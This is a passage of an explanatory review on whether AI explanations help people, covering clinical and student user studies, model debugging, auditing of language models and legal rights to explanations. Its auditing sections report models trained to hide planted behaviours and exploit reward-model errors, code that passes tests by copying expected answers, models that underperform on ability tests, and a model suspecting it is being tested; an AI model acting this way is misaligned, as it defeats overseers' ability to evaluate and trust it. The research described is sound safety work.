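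Written explanations did help the physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI help. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Specialists may benefit more from an explanation if it uses the signs they already look for. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that names such signs and outlines them on the image. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images, half of them melanomas, with the classifier's predictions. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with both the predictions and the explanations.

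The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra image classified correctly per doctor. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The 25 who took part on site, with a dedicated eye-tracking device, had a similar gain, but it was not significant on its own.

Because the explanations always came second, practice could account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. But the research they cite is about radiology, and practice with the tool could help even a doctor who remembered none of the images.

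Bansal's objection also applies here, because the classifier had a higher balanced accuracy in testing (86.5%) than the dermatologists, so following it more often would have helped them. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with it slightly more often with explanations (87.4%) than without (85.5%). We can't tell from the overall scores whether they caught more of its mistakes.

Eye tracking suggests that doctors look harder when they disagree with the classifier. With explanations on the screen, their gaze settled on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Doctors may therefore scrutinize a wrong prediction less when it looks plausible than when it surprises them.

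In an earlier study by Chanda's group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but the gain in accuracy was not significant. The system in that study showed every sign the classifier detected, including doubtful ones, while the later one showed only the sign it was most confident about. Chanda and colleagues think the longer list may have confused people.

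### Visual puzzles and logical arguments

The same kind of explanation can help on one task and not on another. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on students solving Raven's matrices and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. A Raven's matrix is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the student picks the panel that completes the pattern.

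Twenty-seven students solved up to 16 matrices in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

The researchers then compared separate groups of 20 students. Everyone solved ten problems, and the AI was right on six of them. These are some of the results:

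| Task | Added to the prediction | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | Language model's explanation | 57.0% | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Matrices | Probability of each option | 60.5% | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
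| LSAT | Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the matrices, students who read explanations corrected 13 of the 80 wrong predictions they saw, and students who saw probabilities corrected 30. The first version of the paper claimed that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors". The revised version, which has a new title, withdraws that claim because the differences in error correction were not statistically significant. The first version reported the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, which was probably a mistake. None of the aids (explanations, heat maps or probabilities) raised accuracy significantly above the 53.5% that students reached with the prediction alone.

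The LSAT result is the best evidence in this group of experiments that an explanation can help people catch mistakes. Students who saw the language model's explanations corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only the answers. They were also more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time, so they can't have gained simply by following it.

Even so, most of the improvement came from accepting right answers. By the formula for accuracy, accepting more right answers added 16 points (0.6 × 26.7), and correcting more mistakes added 8 points (0.4 × 20). Students who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of the right answers, so they relied on the AI too little. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had 20 students and there were ten difficult questions.

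*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the predictions without meaningfully improving average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, following the AI more often when it was right. Those who read explanations were worse at this, and when the explanations were persuasive, fewer of them beat the AI's accuracy.

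### Why some explanations help

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice, because checking takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes their work, which assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of ten and each uncaught mistake takes ten minutes to fix. Checking a case then saves the user at most one minute on average, so she will sensibly skip a check that takes five minutes. If an explanation shortens the check to 30 seconds, she will do it.

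In one study, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it. Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them took as much effort as doing the task, so people gained nothing by using them.

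Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the user verify the answer. For example, anyone can follow a path drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. If SHAP scores show that an applicant's income counted against her, a loan officer learns something about the model but not whether the applicant would repay the loan, even if the scores are perfectly faithful to the model.

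The experiment with moles is consistent with Fok and Weld's condition. The explanations were easy to read, but a lay person couldn't verify them. To check a statement that a mole's border is irregular, she would need to know how irregular a harmless mole's border can be. A dermatologist knows this, so she can check the same statement. Whether an explanation allows verification therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

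It also fits part of the contrast between matrices and LSAT questions. A student can compare each step of an argument with the passage, but an explanation of a matrix describes shapes in words, which she has to translate back into shapes. But Bansal's team had used LSAT questions too and found no benefit from explanations. In Cohen's study, explanations written by experts helped much less than the language model's, although both were about the same passages. Students rated the language model's text as clearer (4.40 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the experts'), which suggests that the effort of checking also mattered. Cohen and colleagues caution that their two tasks also used different models and differed in how informative the probabilities were, so they can't say which difference caused the result.

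When nobody can verify an answer directly, a measure of the AI's uncertainty may be more useful than an explanation. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the matrices would have been 69.5%, higher than for any group of students, if the program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far ahead of the next and used the student's answer otherwise. They based this on answers they had already collected, so this method needs a fresh test. It also wouldn't have worked on the LSAT questions, where the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

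### Answering before the AI does

People can also reduce their reliance on an AI by forming an opinion before they see its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes designs that make people weigh the evidence themselves from designs that help them understand the AI. The first kind includes cognitive forcing, in which the program makes users answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. It also includes evaluative AI, Tim Miller's proposal that a system give evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

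In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. It reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of presentation matters. In half of the design, participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion, then revised their answer. In the other half, they saw the photograph and the suggestion together, then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The estimated gap was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, both well within the margin of error.

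They still recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, because more people were deferential when the AI's suggestion came first. The share of deferential people rose by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. According to Columbia DBMI, the researchers hadn't expected to see the pattern so clearly in experienced clinicians. The pattern is a reasonable ground for caution, but it relies on the same flawed definition of deference as before, and final accuracy did not change, which would be odd if harmful deference had really increased.

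Answering first may also help only people who can judge their own answers. In Cohen's first experiment, students whose initial answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. A confident student is therefore less likely to adopt a wrong prediction, but also less likely to accept a correct one when her own answer is wrong.

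### Supervising a long task

In all these experiments, people judged one label, number or choice from a list at a time. People increasingly give AI agents tasks with many steps, such as changing a large program, and receive the finished work with a written summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision that an AI shouldn't make as overreliance. None of the experiments measured such delegation, or whether a summary helps a supervisor find the step where an agent went wrong.

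The results on single predictions may not carry over to agents that do long tasks. If a summary omits the faulty step, the supervisor has nothing to verify, and reading the full record could take longer than doing the work. But some of an agent's claims are easy to check. If it reports that a program passes its tests, the supervisor can run them. An experiment could plant one mistake among the steps of a long task and compare three groups of supervisors. All would receive the finished work, the second group would also receive a summary, and the third would receive a summary that links each claim to its evidence. The experiment would also need to include tasks without mistakes, since a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake.

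## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults in a model?

A developer looking for faults has more time than a doctor judging a single prediction, can look at thousands of cases, and can test a suspicion, as researchers did when they pasted the tag from horse pictures onto a picture of a Ferrari. Explanations that are often wrong may still be useful to the developer, because a false lead wastes an experiment rather than harming a patient. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 18 of whom wanted explanations for debugging.

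The horse tag and the pneumonia rule show that explanations can expose real faults. But people rarely publish the faults they missed, so such cases can't show how often a search succeeds. To measure that, researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often investigators find it.

### False cues in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and when given pictures of sky or forest without an animal, it still chose the matching class 97% of the time.

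The researchers compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with a map that marks only the background. The maps from 13 methods resembled it moderately, scoring 0.44 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical. Those from the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1. Heat maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a network that had learned the right label. A map shows which part of a picture influenced the prediction, and in a picture of a dog, that part can be the dog whichever label the network learned.

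Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw predictions and heat maps and rated whether they would recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the three attribution methods tested were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a false cue. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

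Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the task more realistic by not telling some users what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They called a model faulty if adding the same cue to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and sound if the figure was below 10%.

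A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it, where no heat map can point to it. If she does come across a tagged picture, the map may highlight the tag even if the model ignores it. These are the similarities between heat maps of tagged dog photographs and a map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
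| Gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Plain gradients pointed to the tag more closely for the model that ignored it than for the one that relied on it. On hand X-rays, all four methods differed in the right direction, by 0.09 to 0.21. None reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Pasting the cue onto other pictures separates the two kinds of model far more clearly, because the researchers had used that test to sort them, but a developer has to know which cue to paste.

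In the accompanying study, 200 people rated models on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training examples that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a named concept affects a model's output. The median ratings were:

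| Help | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV had an advantage, because someone had to name the cue as a concept before the method could test it. But the paper's table also shows that, without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. That lower rating doesn't identify the fault, but it could be enough to make a developer investigate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

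### Data scientists who misread their tools

People can miss a fault even when the explanation is faithful. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools, SHAP and the additive models in InterpretML, to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants tended to trust both tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

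The result for additive models matters most because their curves are the model and so can't misrepresent it. Kaur's team included Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, who had helped to build or promote these models, so the team probably didn't set out to make them look bad. In the pneumonia case, the people who questioned the asthma rule had worked with doctors and knew how to read the model. People who trust a readable model's charts without questioning them may not find many of its faults.

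### Language models that keep a secret

An auditor of a language model has far more to search, because a fault might appear only in conversations about one subject. Researchers therefore test whether investigators can find a tendency that was deliberately planted in a model trained not to admit to it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on models trained to keep one of three kinds of secret, and compared the oracles with the best earlier tools for reading a model's internals. The oracle named a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those tools. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the model was following, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier tool 52%.

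The best method that needed no access to the internals was to make the model write the user's next message, starting with words such as "The secret is". Oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three kinds of secret. The researchers also asked the oracle two versions of a direct question about the secret and reported the better one. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret a model has can't do this.

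In a harder test, an auditing agent had to work out what six models had learned from extra training on bad medical advice, risky investments or dangerous sports. With an oracle, it averaged 2 out of 5, which means it could name the subject of the training but did not notice that anything was wrong. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

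### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from existing tests might not carry over to real debugging, and called for a collection of deliberately faulty models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is such a collection for language models. It contains versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

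The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They then trained one model of each pair more strongly than the other to resist confessing.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questions the target, uses whatever tool it has, and finally makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each target and set of tools, with these overall results:

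| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing varied inputs | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's replies, with a second model's help | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
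| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools run the target on many varied inputs. Tools that read or change the target's internals helped most on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and less strongly against confessing. On those targets, the five tools of this kind averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for continuing plain text. Across all targets trained more strongly against confessing, these five tools did slightly worse than chat alone. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

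Explanations look more useful in individual cases. Some target models were critical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest group, the investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs using chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used the model's internals helped, but having the model write users' messages exposed the behavior in 14 or 15 runs. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

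### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three ways it arises.

In two thirds of the runs, the investigator never used the tool that makes the target continue plain text. This explains much of the benefit of a second model, which generates the inputs without relying on the investigator to propose them.

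In other runs, the tool distracted the investigator. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. It spent half of those runs testing ideas taken from the transcripts, such as whether the target had a goal of self-preservation. Steering targets towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up on these false confessions.

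The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One target wrote programs that passed tests only because it had copied in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

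A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence. But people also have trouble using explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations are often generated and then discarded, and 13 of the 34 respondents in their survey had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

### Finding the motive behind odd habits

AuditBench doesn't cover natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which came out three months later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one on a single, more elaborate target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The target's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study lists 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this.

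The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wins only if it discovers that the target knows its odd habits exploit such errors. Three of four human teams uncovered this objective in an earlier game, but past successes depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic reports that without that data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. In a typical win, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

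This is the best evidence that reading activations can help where talking to the model fails, but three details weaken it. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a dictionary feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and a real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours tools that supply it. Finally, the NLA mostly helped explain odd habits that had already come up in conversation, and did not significantly increase the number the auditor found.

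Searching the training data can be simpler. When the auditor had only the part of the data that contained the invented study, it often searched for "reward model", found the study almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA. When it had all the training data, it did worse because it mostly searched the later stages of training, and in this case the NLA helped.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

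Anthropic used NLAs in its safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In two of the main cases, the problem was already visible in Claude's behaviour, and the NLA suggested a cause. Automated tests had shown that Claude sometimes ignored a tool's result, and anyone reading its answers could see when they were in the wrong language.

In the language case, the researchers first checked whether the NLA mentioned foreign languages at random. They counted language names in its descriptions for five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The right language appeared well before Claude began to write in it, and other foreign languages hardly appeared. This pattern led them to suspect the training data, where they later found the faulty examples.

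When Claude ignored its calculation tool, the descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where it gave its answer. The researchers inferred from this timing that Claude had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. Tracing dictionary features supported the rest of the NLA's account but didn't test this inference.

The other main finding was that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. This matters because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary use. The researchers also made the tests more realistic and shifted Claude's activations towards or away from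 a pattern associated with being tested. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers shifted the activations towards the pattern and less often when they shifted them away from it.

They accept that asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test might also work. They prefer the NLA because Claude, when asked, could draw new conclusions or answer dishonestly. Both are good reasons, but only a direct comparison could show how much the NLA adds.

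### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Planted faults are also harder to find in one way, because researchers train the models to conceal them, whereas Claude's answers in Russian were not concealed. The large differences between groups of models in AuditBench suggest that success in finding one kind of planted fault does not reliably predict success even with another planted kind.

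All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knows there is one to find. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. This is a serious omission, because heat maps often highlighted a tag that the model ignored.

On present evidence, an auditor should start with varied prompts, which found more planted behaviours than reading activations did and need no access to the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on ability tests. If a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, more tests of the same kind may not reveal this, so evidence from its activations becomes more valuable.

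## What must people be told about decisions made about them?

An auditor can run a model thousands of times, but a person turned down by a lender or a benefits office usually gets one letter. She may need the letter both to contest the decision and to learn what to change before she applies again.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that counterfactual explanations can serve both purposes without anyone explaining how the model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 and would have approved her if she had earned £45,000.

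### Finding the nearest approval

Training holds the records fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. For an applicant x, a program looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered applicant, y′ is the output she wants, and d is the distance between the original and altered applicants. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

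The distance needs a common scale for years and money. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. Half of all applicants lie within this deviation of the median. Suppose it is 10 for income, 4 for debts and 3 for years in the job, with money in thousands. The applicant with an income of 40, debts of 15 and two years in her job scored −1.1 and needed zero. These changes would all have been enough:

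| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 62 | 22 / 10 | 2.20 |
| Debts of 4 | 11 / 4 | 2.75 |
| 7.5 years in the job | 5.5 / 3 | 1.83 |
| Income of 50 and debts of 9 | 10 / 10 + 6 / 4 | 2.50 |

The search would return the third row. If the program squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest approval would instead have an income of 47.1, debts of 12.7 and 4.6 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it tends to change only a few features, which makes the answer easier to understand.

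### True answers that don't help

Every counterfactual in the table is true of the formula, and so are countless others. In the nearest one, the applicant stays in her job for another five and a half years, which is of little use as advice. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change, but someone at the lender still has to choose them.

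The calculation also holds every other feature constant. If the applicant finds a new job that pays 62, her years in the job drop to zero, her score is −0.4, and the lender refuses her again. She would need a salary of 70. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. They suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career, but think a full causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. Their simpler method is still good for spotting errors in the data. If the letter gives 62 as an income that would have been enough and she already earns 62, the lender has the wrong figure.

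Some counterfactuals require impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When the distance measure ignored the features' different scales, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Better scaling fixed this, but one black student's counterfactual then changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and the student's race to white.

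She can't act on that, but it gives her strong grounds for a complaint, because it shows that the prediction depended on her race. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that race played no part, since each counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depended. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

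This leaves a loophole. If the lender with the postcode network lets its program vary only income, the program might find that an enormous salary would have changed the decision. A letter reporting that result would be accurate but wouldn't reveal that the network used postcodes.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. Article 15 does entitle people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers disagreed about what that meant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 15 as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation".

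An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm gave her a score, said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

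An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed much more: the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice set a different standard, requiring the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. A complex formula on its own isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Vienna court could decide that it is enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

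The words "actually applied" mean that an unfaithful explanation doesn't satisfy this standard. If the assessment sent to the operator differed from the one the firm described to her, the firm has to explain the one it sent. The lender with the postcode network couldn't rely on its letter about income either, because the letter wouldn't tell the applicant that the lender had used her postcode. But the ruling doesn't expressly entitle her to the material the expert wanted her to use to check the firm's account, so a plausible but false explanation could go unnoticed.

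The rules on trade secrets may make explanations easier to check. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority that holds the formula can compare the explanation with it, even if the applicant never sees it. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases.

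An interpretable model would make compliance much easier. The lender could describe its one-line loan formula in a few sentences, and an official could check the description with a calculator. But if a firm sells scores, an honest description of a very short formula gives away most of its product.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the Court held in the SCHUFA case in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the case herself.

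### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing people's credit and their eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs correctly and override them.

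In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, for uses such as credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

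The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for it, so formally the right already applies.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The rules that define a high-risk system are postponed until December 2027, so a bank could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system before then. Systems already on the market by that date are subject to the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would also exempt a bank that keeps using an old system from giving explanations under Article 86. Public authorities, however, have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis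 for requesting an explanation.

Article 86 also requires less than the Court did in the Austrian case. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank might reply that its system estimated a 30% risk of default and that its limit is 20%. That reply would be true and arguably cover both points, but it would not explain how the model arrived at 30%. An outright false explanation should not meet the requirement if the Court reads "meaningful" as it did under the GDPR. An interpretable model would let the bank give a better answer, but the bank may not need such a model to comply.

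Under Article 14, a provider might offer an explanation as a tool for interpreting outputs, but a trial in which supervisors try to catch the system's mistakes would be better evidence of compliance, even for interpretable models. A plausible but unfaithful explanation shouldn't be enough, because a supervisor who misunderstands the model can't interpret its output correctly. A faithful explanation wouldn't prove compliance either, since explanations often fail to help people catch wrong predictions.

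### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before anyone used neural networks to assess applicants. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

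The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose people who only just pass under the loan formula have an average income of 48, debts of 10 and three years in the job:

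| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Debts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | −0.6 | −0.2 |

One method would rank years in the job as the first reason, and the other would rank it last. Both lists accurately reflect the formula, so the lender still has to choose a baseline even when the model is fully readable.

The calculation is easy for a scoring system or an additive model. For a black box, the lender must estimate each factor's contribution with an attribution method, and these methods often disagree. An inaccurate reason is unlawful however the lender obtained it, but a lender could send one without realising, and the applicant would have no way to tell. Of the legal standards discussed here, this one gives lenders the clearest reason to prefer interpretable models.

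The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, addressed the problem in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. Legal commentary published on JD Supra advised lenders to understand their models well enough to give accurate reasons, and warned that buying a model from another company was no excuse. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) said that lenders using AI could tick reasons on the regulator's sample form only if those reasons were specific and accurate.

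The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position is that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if this is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The Act and Regulation B still apply, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the bureau's guidance on what that means for complex models, and a replacement seems unlikely soon. When the bureau withdrew guidance on a different lending question in January 2026, it concluded that nothing beyond Regulation B was needed, according to CU Times.

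These rules cover only lenders. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who takes adverse action based on a consumer report to notify the person affected, as the CFPB noted in the Federal Register (2024). People who are refused a public benefit usually have to rely on other laws.

An examiner with access to a lender's model could test the reasons given in its refusal letters. She could take a sample of refused applicants, change only the factor named as the main reason to the level of people who were narrowly approved, and run the model again. If the outputs hardly changed, the stated reasons would be suspect. To check whether the model also relies on a factor that the letters never mention, such as postcode, she would have to vary that factor too.
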